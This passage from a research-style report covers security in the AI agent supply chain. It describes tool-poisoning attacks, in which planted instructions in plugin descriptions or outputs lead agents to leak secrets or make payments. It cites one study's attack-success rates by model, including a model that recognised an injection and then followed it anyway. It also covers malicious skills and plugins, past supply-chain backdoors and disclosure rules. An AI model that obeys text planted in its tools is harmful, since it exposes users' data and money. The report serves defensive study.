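With an upstream repair, one team designs the fix instead of 200, but the fix would not reach every deployment "instantly". Each project must first move to the new SDK version, and each deployer must then install the project's update. If a fraction $p$ of projects adopt a repair and a fraction $u$ of their deployers install it, the share of deployments protected is $p \times u$, assuming the projects are equally popular. With 200 separate patches, $p$ might be 0.8. If $u$ is 0.7, 56% of deployments are protected. With an upstream repair, $p$ might rise to 0.95, because moving to a new version is easier than designing a defence, and the protected share would rise to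 66.5%. Most of the remaining deployments would be unprotected only because their deployers had not installed the update.

The upstream repair also has a drawback that the downstream patches avoid. Perhaps 30 of the 200 projects deliberately let their users start any program, as a tool for software developers might. A strict SDK would break those 30, and some would stay on the old version and miss later security repairs. A compromise is to make the strict behaviour the default and let developers switch it off. The other 170 projects would be protected when they updated, and the 30 would have made a visible choice that they could be asked to justify.

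Even then, somebody has to protect users in the meantime. MCP's new deprecation policy requires at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it. If the maintainers marked the free choice of command for removal, products would need their own defences for at least that long. For OX's flaw, each product should close its settings page to strangers now, which is a quick and local repair, and the SDKs should adopt a safer default later, which would also protect developers who have not yet heard of the problem.

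Some flaws recur without anyone repairing them at a common source. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, the French state's digital directorate and an Indonesian city each repaired the same weakness in their own MCP plugins. The weakness, server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make a server send requests to places the outsider cannot reach directly. Those five repairs don't protect other organisations with the same flaw, and many others could have it. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that OX later analysed more than 15,000 MCP servers and found security shortcomings.

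An upstream change can also create new work downstream. Since July, a plugin that must remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, issues an identifier called a handle, and the model passes it back. The Agentic AI Foundation warns tool authors that if a handle carries unlimited power, "you've moved the risk from one layer to another". Before the release, the security company Akamai took a similar view, which SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarised: the revision removes some risks from the protocol but leaves more for developers to manage. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, draws the same conclusion from two years of building agents with MCP.

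### Tool poisoning across eleven frameworks

Unlike the flaw in the STDIO dispute, prompt injection has no candidate for a single upstream repair. In one form of it, *tool poisoning*, an attacker plants instructions in a plugin's description of its own tools, and the harness copies that description into the model's input before the task begins.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested which layers resist tool poisoning. They combined eleven agent frameworks (the libraries from which developers build harnesses), plus OpenAI's plain API for comparison, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, giving 9,720 combinations. In each run the agent received an ordinary task, five legitimate tools, a folder containing a fake secret, and a second plugin with misleading descriptions. A monitored server recorded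 anything the agent sent to the supposed attacker.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict, but this figure measures how often the agent obeyed the attacker more than how often a secret was stolen. The secret verifiably reached the monitored server in only 12.1% of the successes. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had made a tool call the attacker wanted. Many of those calls went to dummy tools that recorded the request and sent nothing, so they could not have produced a theft in the experiment.

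The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The two Mistral models show that newer models are not always safer. The figure for Fable 5 excludes runs in which the provider's filter blocked the request before the model answered. Counting all of those runs as successful attacks would raise the figure to 13.5%. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 called the text a prompt injection and then followed its instructions anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli caution that their scenarios come from published attacks, which some models may have seen in training.

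The frameworks differed much less. In nine of the twelve set-ups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, and none checked descriptions for planted instructions. The two lowest rates were side effects of other design choices. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked some scenarios before they reached the model. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.

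The harness matters even when nobody has designed it as a defence. The protection in Pydantic AI and AG2 was accidental, but it still worked. Even among the nine similar set-ups, Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points depending on the framework. These are Shaikh and Montaruli's own results, so their conclusion that all the resistance they observed came from the models is too strong.

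### Five rejected reports

Before publishing, the researchers sent five private reports to four organisations, all of which declined to treat them as vulnerabilities.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejection | Who is left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK maintainers | A tool that changes after approval | The protection is "host-side review of tool calls" | The harness |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from plugins | The library should pass information on exactly as received | Not stated |
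| LangChain | Tool inputs that escape a format check | The behaviour is "functioning as intended" | Not stated |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A change in a tool's declared format | The attacker must already control a plugin, and AutoGen's documentation treats plugins as trusted | The deployer, by implication |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | This is "trusted configuration behavior", and users should vet plugins as they would any outside service | The deployer |

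Shaikh and Montaruli infer that "no layer of the stack claims ownership of agent security". Five reports are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and only one was specifically about tool poisoning. Microsoft's response concerned AutoGen, but the experiments used AG2, a separate project that grew out of it. Most importantly, none of the reports went to a model provider, although the researchers attribute all the resistance they found to the models. At least one provider, Anthropic, accepts part of the responsibility, since it trains and monitors against prompt injection.

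There are also signs of responsibility being assigned or accepted elsewhere. The consent rule places a definite duty on harnesses. The Model Context Protocol project assigns the isolation of local programs to its transports working group. Although deepset rejected the report, it promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

A narrower claim survives these objections: each supplier gave a defensible reason why someone else should do the checking, but together those reasons leave it to whoever assembles the finished agent. In the bookkeeping case, that is a firm that has never heard of plugin P. The MCP maintainers rely on the harness to review tool calls, but LangChain, whose library many developers use to build a harness, says the library is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Plugin makers draw boundaries too. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP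 server*, for example, excludes the underlying model's weaknesses from the threats it considers.

### What each layer can do about prompt injection

Every layer can make prompt injection rarer or less harmful, in different ways.

| Layer | What it can reduce | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How often the model obeys planted text | Some attacks still work, and an update can change the rate |
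| Protocol and SDKs | Forged or silently altered tool descriptions, through signatures and fingerprints | A genuine author can sign hostile text |
| Harness | Duplicate tool names, suspicious descriptions, risky actions without approval | Rephrased attacks, and people who approve without reading |
| Plugin author | The chance that an intruder gets into an update | No help if the author is the attacker |
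| Deployer | The number of plugins and the agent's access to money and data | A useful agent needs some access |
| Outside system | The size and speed of the damage | Orders that look normal and stay within the limits |

The underlying problem is that a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input. A harness cannot solve this by deleting every instruction from a tool description, because a good description includes instructions on when and how to use the tool. A simple description scanner built by Shaikh and Montaruli rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained legitimate instructions to use a different tool instead.

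The scanner would not have helped the bookkeeping firm, because P's hidden instructions arrived in its answer about the tax number. P's description never changed, so a fingerprint of it would still have matched. Model M's resistance and a person's approval of the payment could still have worked as defences. Suppose M obeys such text 2% of the time and the employee misses 10% of the bad payments. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 500 succeeds. They may well not be independent, because an attacker can write text that both persuades the model and makes the payment look routine to the employee.

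A spending limit works even if no one recognises the attack. If the bank or the harness had capped the agent's payments to new accounts at 1,000 a day, the firm would have lost at most 1,000 that day instead of 60,000. The cap would not have prevented the leak of 400 clients' records.

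## What do earlier software supply-chain failures teach about inherited components?

Plugin P reached the bookkeeping firm inside a template, and someone the firm did not know had taken over maintaining it. Ordinary software had both problems long before agents existed. Developers build most programs partly from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from a public registry. A package usually relies on other packages, called its dependencies. Every package has a maintainer who decides what goes into the next version, and many maintainers are unpaid volunteers.

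### event-stream: a handover to a stranger

event-stream was a JavaScript package for handling streams of data. Hundreds of applications used it, and it averaged about two million downloads a week, according to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, did little more than merge other people's changes. Wayne, in *Stamping on eventstream*, recounts that a user called right9ctrl offered to take over that September, and that Tarr signed over the access rights.

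On 9 September the new maintainer released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained malicious code. npm, which runs the main JavaScript registry, explains how the code worked in *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). The code used the loading project's description as a decryption key, so it did nothing unless that project was Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. Inside the finished Copay app, it looked for accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash and sent their private keys to an outside server.

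Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency on 20 November, about ten weeks after it was added (Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*). npm's security team heard of it on 26 November, removed the malicious versions and took over the event-stream package. Microsoft's *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* describes how the company also blocked them in its own developer tools. Copay first said that none of its released versions contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did, and users were advised not to open them. Those users bore the risk of theft, and everyone who depended on event-stream had to check whether they were affected. npm gave no figure for stolen coins, and no court appears to have held anyone liable.

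Wayne warns against looking for a single root cause, even though right9ctrl is the obvious culprit. Tarr needed nobody's approval to hand the widely used event-stream package to a stranger, and the developers whose applications depended on it had no say.

### Log4Shell: a flaw in a component nobody had listed

Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program does. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, traces the Log4Shell flaw to July 2013, when someone in the open-source community asked for a look-up feature and supplied the code, and the volunteers who maintained Log4j accepted it. An attacker who got certain text into a program's log, for instance by typing it into a form, could make the computer fetch and run hostile code. The Board concluded that an expert review could have caught the flaw, but that the volunteers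 had no resources for one.

On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. The developers added a fix to the public code on 5 December without issuing a warning. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat, and Apache released the fixed version the next day, earlier than planned. Researchers then found other flaws, and Apache issued three more upgrades before the end of the month.

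Finding every copy of Log4j took far longer than repairing the library. Thousands of other packages contained it, and Apache had no list of who used it. Many organisations had to wait for their own suppliers to tell them whether they were affected. The US agency CISA published a list of vulnerable products to help them. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about a year's work for sixteen people. The US Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because nobody collected reports centrally.

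The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, put legal pressure on the companies that used Log4j by threatening legal action against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from its flaw. No court appears to have held Log4j's maintainers liable. They had no paying customers to sue them, unlike CrowdStrike, which faced lawsuits over a faulty update in 2024.

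From 22 December, news media reported that China's industry ministry had suspended Alibaba from a partnership for sharing information on threats. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days. Alibaba told the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after it had told Apache. The ministry later told the Board that Alibaba's work was "worthy of recognition" but did not answer its question about sanctions, so the Board could not verify the reason for the reported suspension. The Board feared that early reports to the ministry would give the Chinese government time to exploit flaws before anyone fixed them. It also feared that punishing Alibaba would deter researchers from going to the maintainer first, a step that European law has since made a duty for manufacturers.

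### XZ Utils: two years of earning trust

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as "an unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor called Jia Tan, whose first patch, in October 2021, was harmless. Between April and June 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 Jia Tan published the releases.

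On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a back door. On some Linux systems, it let the attacker run any command through SSH, the usual service for remote access, without logging in. Jia Tan had hidden the code in compression test files. TechTarget reported that the script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public Git repository, so someone reviewing the repository would not have found it. The archives also had a valid signature. Collin confirmed in a statement carried by Openwall (2024) that Jia Tan had created and signed them.

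Andres Freund, a software developer, found the back door and told Debian and other Linux distributors privately on 28 March. Debian returned to an older version the same day, and Freund warned the public on 29 March. By then the back door had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. The distributors did most of the emergency work, which for Debian included rebuilding the machines it uses to build its software. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts, so Collin could not use the site when the project needed him. Nobody appears to have established who Jia Tan was, and it appears that nobody has been held liable.

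### postmark-mcp: a false name and one added line

In September 2025 a developer known as phanpak published an MCP plugin on npm called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi Security, which exposed the plugin, found that phanpak had copied the code from Postmark's genuine project. The first fifteen versions did only what was advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

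The Hacker News' *First malicious MCP server found* (2025) dates the Postmark plugin's upload to 15 September, and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the malicious update to 17 September. If both dates are right, the plugin had a clean record of only two days, although Koi describes it as having become part of developers' daily work. By contrast, Jia Tan had worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before adding the back door.

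Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer deleted the package from npm after 1,643 downloads, but installed copies remained. Users had to uninstall the package, replace any passwords or keys they had sent through it and search their email logs. Postmark, whose name had made the plugin credible, could only say it had no connection with the plugin (Paubox). Here too, no court appears to have held anyone liable.

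### How many OpenClaw skills are malicious?

At the start of 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw's skills (*ASTELD*, 2026). On 1 February, Koi disclosed a campaign, ClawHavoc, whose skills posed as useful tools and installed programs that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 included instructions for the user or the agent to install fake "required" software first.

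Researchers sampled skills in very different ways. Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned every skill ClawHub had ever hosted up to 3 February, then checked flagged skills by hand until they ran out of time. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, took the latest public version of each skill on 31 May and used the marketplace's own automated verdicts. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected skills from several registries and confirmed the malicious ones by their behaviour. It also cites a much higher estimate from Cisco.

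| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub, size not given | Malicious, over 800 | About 20% |
| Koi, in *ASTELD* | 2,857 | Malicious, 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, in *ASTELD* | Over 10,700 | Malicious, at least 824 | About 8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical issue, 534 | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by hand, 76 | 1.9% |
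| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | "Suspicious" verdict, 25,504 | 37.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | "Malicious" verdict, 206 | 0.3% |
| Behavioural study, in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | Malicious, confirmed by behaviour, 157 | 0.16% |
| *Context Matters* | 27,111 | Flagged by at least one of five scanners | 19.3% |
| *Context Matters* | 27,111 | Flagged by all five, 33 | 0.12% |

Some of the gap comes from ClawHub's rapid growth. Cisco and Bitdefender counted similar numbers of malicious skills, but 800 is 20% of a marketplace with 4,000 skills and only 8% of one with 10,700, so the choice of date could more than halve the percentage. The May figure is low partly because it comes from a list of skills that were still public, which leaves out those the marketplace had already removed.

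The totals depend even more on definitions. A skill can be labelled "suspicious" only because it has wide powers and explains them poorly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' count of 76 is a minimum, because they did not check everything their scanner flagged. Copies also inflate the totals. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports a later count of 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The AI Incident Database records another Bitdefender estimate, 17% of a February sample, and notes that many of those skills seemed to be clones with slightly different names.

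A user who installs 20 skills at random has a $1-(1-p)^{20}$ chance of getting at least one malicious skill, where $p$ is the malicious share. That is about 6% if $p$ is 0.3%, and 92% if it is 12%. People don't choose at random, but choosing popular skills is not a reliable defence. The ClawHavoc attackers inflated their skills' download counts, and MITRE (2026) describes a test in which researchers exploited marketplace weaknesses to give a poisoned skill more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

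### What the marketplace did

After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines. Koc and colleagues report that by the end of May, ClawHub had added two more scanners, one that checked for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checked for risky instructions and excessive powers. A language model used the three results and information about the skill's origin to reach a verdict. ClawHub also had a procedure for taking down malicious skills, but cryptographic signing was still only a proposal.

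Using several scanners was sensible. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. No scanner flagged 50 of them, and those verdicts were based on other information, such as the skill's origin. But the data published by Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, include no human judgements to check the verdicts against.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two annotators with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the annotators thought a person should review, and the worst caught 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the annotators would still have sent about 24% for review. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly, and needing review is much less serious than being malicious.

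Other users provide little extra scrutiny, since 78% of the skills in Xiong and Zhang's June snapshot had neither a star nor a comment. Outside researchers had found much of the malware, but ClawHub became harder for them to study because the public archive of skill files became inaccessible during Xiong and Zhang's work and the site stopped showing the text of comments. Reports of malware did not always lead to its removal. Eight of the 76 skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had confirmed as malicious were still available when the researchers published their findings.

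Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommended holding back any skill with a critical finding until a person had reviewed it. Even reviewing every "suspicious" skill would be feasible. If each review took fifteen minutes, the 25,504 in the May snapshot would take about 6,400 hours, a fifth of the hours one US department spent on Log4j. Keeping up with new skills at the peak would be harder. Developers created at least 26,000 in March alone, and if the same share were suspicious, reviewing them would have occupied about fifteen people full-time that month. Reviewing updates would add to the work.

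### What an ingredient list would have shown

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, ideally with each one's version and supplier. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for that component instead of inspecting every program.

| Case | What an SBOM could have shown | What it would have missed |
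|---|---|---|
| event-stream | flatmap-stream as a new dependency | The stranger in charge and the purpose of the code |
| Log4Shell | Which products contained Log4j, and which version | The flaw, until someone reported it |
| XZ Utils | Version 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 | The back door in a correctly signed release |
| postmark-mcp | Version 1.0.16, if the list covered plugins | The added line |
| ClawHub malware | The skill and its files | Programs the skill told the agent to download |

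An SBOM therefore helps people find a component they already know to be bad. It should have been especially useful for Log4Shell, but none of the SBOM users interviewed by the Cyber Safety Review Board reported having found Log4j with one. The lists described components inconsistently, often lacked version numbers and were hard to process automatically.

Even a good list of components must also be checked against the right database. postmark-mcp had no CVE, according to Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), so a tool that looked only for CVEs would have missed it. A separate public record of malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), listed the bad version the day after Koi's report.

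Agents can also load tools and instructions while running, after the SBOM has been compiled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that told the agent to check Moltbook's website every few hours for a new version and download it. An SBOM that was correct when the user installed the skill could be out of date within hours. The same is true of a plugin that changes on a remote server.

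For such tools, the harness would have to log each plugin it called, the plugin's address and reported version, and a fingerprint of any instructions it loaded. In the bookkeeping case, the firm could have learned from an SBOM for harness H's template that it had P, but not which version of P was running on the day of the payment.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

A change of owner poses the same danger for agent plugins. A marketplace could tell users when a plugin changes owner, and the harness could treat the next update as a new plugin that needs approval. This would have drawn attention to the right release of event-stream. It would have helped much less against Jia Tan, who had been publishing releases for eleven months before adding the back door, and not at all against postmark-mcp, which never changed owner.

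Hidden shared components are also a problem for agents. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 flaws in MCP software from 119 candidate CVE records. Five were in SDKs, and two of those had spread widely. A company may have an SDK inside several products without knowing it, as many did with Log4j.

Reading the code before installing it helps less with skills, because a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions that a code scanner may not flag. But most of the ClawHub malware relied on persuading someone to install a program, so older defences against malicious downloads remain useful.

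Waiting to install updates so that others find the problems first has mixed results. To avoid the malicious releases, a company would have had to wait 8 days for postmark-mcp, 34 for XZ Utils and 72 for event-stream, counting from the release to the first public report. Waiting to install the Log4Shell repair would have been a mistake, because attackers were already exploiting the flaw when the repair came out. A company could delay ordinary updates and install security repairs at once, but it would have to trust the maintainer to label them correctly, and Jia Tan presented the second version of the XZ Utils back door as a bug fix. Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils, but if plugin P runs on its owner's server, the bookkeeping firm can neither do that nor delay the update, so it can only stop using P.

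## How is a flaw disclosed when many vendors are affected?

The bookkeeping firm can stop using plugin P at once, but other businesses that built agents from harness H's template will keep using it until someone warns them. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the usual way to give such a warning, developed around flaws that one company could confirm and patch. A flaw in an agent may involve several companies, and part of it may be a tendency of the model, which nobody can patch in the ordinary sense.

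### The steps of a disclosure

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers handle disclosures. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a loop in which people keep asking what to do with information about a flaw and "who else should I tell?" until nobody is left to tell. In CVD, the "vendor" is whoever makes or maintains the product, whether or not they are paid for it.

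| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder works out that some behaviour is a security flaw | An attacker has found it too |
| Private report | The finder sends the vendor a description and a way to reproduce the flaw | The vendor has no contact address |
| Confirmation | The vendor reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is | The vendor decides that it isn't a flaw |
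| Repair | The vendor writes and tests a fix | The fix takes longer than agreed |
| Publication | Vendor and finder publish the details, usually with a CVE | Someone publishes early |
| Deployment | Users install the fix | They don't |

Between the private report and publication, the parties keep the flaw secret until a set date under an agreement called an *embargo*. For vendors, the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with outsiders, including how to receive reports and publish advisories, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers investigating and fixing the flaw internally.

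Unless the parties have signed a contract, the embargo is a courtesy to the vendor. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out when it ends. If a vendor has reviewed a report and declined to act, the finder may publish or go to a coordinator. This applied to the researchers whose tool-poisoning reports four organisations rejected. If a vendor stops answering, the finder may publish once the agreed date has passed and the vendor has been silent for at least two weeks. If they never agreed on a date, the finder waits six weeks from the vendor's last reply. If attackers are already using the flaw, the embargo has no purpose and everyone should publish whatever advice they have.

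Many finders avoid negotiating each date by announcing a standard deadline. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* describes 90 days as common practice and names Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, as its best-known follower. The finder publishes the flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline keeps a vendor from postponing the repair indefinitely, but users are exposed if the vendor misses it. CERT/CC therefore recommends granting more time to a vendor that is cooperating and can explain the delay.

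### Why embargoes fail as parties are added

Older guidance assumed one finder and one vendor. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, revised its guidelines for cases with many parties because that model no longer fitted. Security Magazine lists third-party software and supply-chain vulnerabilities among the reasons. FIRST does not recommend a single deadline.

Suppose each vendor that knows about a flaw has a 1% chance per month of leaking it. If the risks are independent, the probability that $n$ vendors keep the flaw secret for $m$ months is $0.99^{nm}$. Over three months, that is 97% for one vendor, 74% for ten and 22% for fifty. Cutting the embargo to one month raises the figure for fifty vendors to about 60%. CERT/CC recommends shorter embargoes for larger cases for this reason. But larger cases also tend to take longer to repair, according to CERT/CC's *How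 to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*.

A fix to open-source software can reveal the flaw, because anyone can read the changed code. Log4j's fix was public for four days before the first public post about the flaw. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to set up a private place to work on patches and a list of parties to notify early.

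Attackers can also try to exploit a flaw before it is published, even without a leak. In October 2026, the PHP Foundation fixed two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, after AI-assisted research into an attack called PHP2Shell. Syed and Khan (2026) report in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that Amazon's cloud business saw attempts to exploit PHP before the disclosure. Amazon was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems, and there is no evidence that the attackers used AI.

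Early notice is also unfair to anyone left off the list. A company that supplies a component often doesn't know who builds on it, and CERT/CC treats a large number of unknown downstream vendors as a reason to publish sooner. Those vendors then learn about the flaw from the publication, which is also how the supplier learns who they are. If the supplier knows its customers, a longer embargo can give them time to build the fix into their own products.

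A *coordinator* is a third party that finds contacts, passes on reports, proposes dates and helps settle disputes. It can also keep the finder anonymous. Fifty organisations would need 1,225 lines of communication to deal with one another directly, but only fifty if they all went through a coordinator. Finders may bring in a coordinator if they lack time or experience, or if a vendor has threatened researchers before.

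Vendors' disclosure rules may also conflict. If one vendor insists on publishing quickly, the others can shorten the embargo, tell that vendor later than everyone else, or leave it out until publication. CERT/CC considers leaving it out nearly always the worst option. Under the second option, an agent's harness developer, whose customers must install an update, might learn of the flaw several weeks before a model provider that can change its hosted service overnight. The model provider's users would be unprotected during those weeks.

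### Who may assign a CVE, and how many

Only organisations that the CVE Program has authorised as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can assign CVEs. There were 480 CNAs in 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025). They include software companies, open-source foundations, government agencies and firms that run bug bounties (schemes that pay for reports of flaws).

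The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, the first chance to assign a CVE number. That CNA can refuse. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another CNA assign the number.

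Other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that its product has a vulnerability, but the rules contain no such instruction for a finding that it has none. A CNA that still cannot decide after a fair effort should assign a CVE number.

Counting the flaws is harder when several products are involved:

| Situation | Number of CVEs |
|---|---|
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | One, which all of them share |
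| Several products use the same protocol or function, and a secure way to use it exists | One for each vulnerable product |
| Several products use it, and no secure way exists | One for all |
| Nobody is sure | One for each product, as a recommendation |

These rules apply to the dispute over how MCP's software kits start local programs. If developers can use that function safely, as the MCP project held, each careless product has its own flaw and needs its own CVE. If no product can use it safely, or if the vulnerable code is in the kits, the shared design that OX Security complained about would need a single CVE. The separate CVEs in OX's advisory fit the project's view but don't prove it right, because each reflects a decision about one product. With separate CVEs, someone who runs a product that has the same weakness but no CVE of its own won't find a record by searching for the product's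 name.

Practice has varied for protocols too. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* compares two flaws in how products implemented HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages. Neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and neither had one fix that worked for all products. Yet Rapid Reset received a single CVE for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood received dozens for individual products.

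A program written purely as malware gets no CVE. A legitimate product altered to do harm may get one, but no CNA has to assign it. These rules allow cases like postmark-mcp, which had no CVE.

### Disputing a refusal

A finder who reports a flaw privately and is told it isn't a vulnerability must use the dispute process and send the CNA written reasons and evidence. The first version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* gave the CNA three business days to acknowledge the dispute and five to decide on it. VulDB's *CNA Rules* records that a second version replaced the first in July 2025.

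The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a case without naming the parties. A vendor rejected a researcher's report, and a second CNA took up the dispute on the researcher's behalf. MITRE, which supervised both CNAs, put them in touch. The vendor's CNA asked for more time, and the second CNA eventually published the record itself. A vendor's refusal can therefore delay a CVE number without preventing it.

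Board members also said they meant the 72-hour limit to run from the decision that a vulnerability exists, not from the first report, and conceded that ambiguous wording had misled people. The August rules seem stricter for public flaws, since they count a Root's 72 hours from when it hears of the refusal. The same rule sets no time limit for a flaw that is still secret, so an impatient finder has some reason to publish.

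Few CVE records are openly disputed. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley found that, of about 40,000 records labelled 2025, 120 carried a "disputed" tag in early January 2026, and CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. This count excludes flaws that never received a number, such as those where the vendor refused one and the finder gave up.

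### When the flaw is a model's behaviour

The CVE rules forbid a CNA to refuse a number solely because the technology is artificial intelligence. They don't specify whether a model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text it reads is a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) excludes unsafe model behaviour from its CVE policy, including *jailbreaks* (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules), other ways around its policies, and false statements, and directs such reports to separate channels. OpenAI also generally assigns no CVE to flaws on its own servers, where it runs its main models, so a CVE search reveals little about those models.

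Ordinary CVD relies on the vendor reproducing the flaw and then showing that it is gone. A model's responses vary, so both steps become statistical. Suppose a prompt injection succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts. A standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so the finder cannot yet be confident that it works more than half the time. With 70 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. After the provider retrains the model, 100 failed attacks in a row would still be consistent with a success rate of nearly 3%. A reworded attack may also succeed as often as it did before the retraining.

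Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applies different rules to different kinds of flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, a flaw counts as a *security vulnerability* only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. The category includes a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works across many dangerous subjects. Transluce reports a vulnerability to the developer first and generally publishes it within 60 days. Most other problems with a model's conduct, such as flattery, manipulation or deception, count as *behavioural flaws*.

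Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of a behavioural flaw. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. For many behavioural flaws, secrecy doesn't help. For example, people choosing a chatbot for a teenager benefit from knowing which ones encourage self-harm, and that information is of very little use to an attacker.

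Prompt injection fits neither category well, because it allows theft but has no complete fix. The bookkeeping case might therefore need two reports. H's failure to hold a large payment for approval has an obvious fix, so it suits the 60-day procedure. M's tendency to follow P's text has no such fix and doesn't suit that procedure, but a provider would still want to know about it before attackers read about it.

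Transluce also sometimes withholds some of the prompts that triggered a flaw. A developer that has all of them could train its model to resist exactly those prompts, and the flaw would appear fixed. Someone who finds an ordinary software bug has less reason to withhold the inputs that trigger it.

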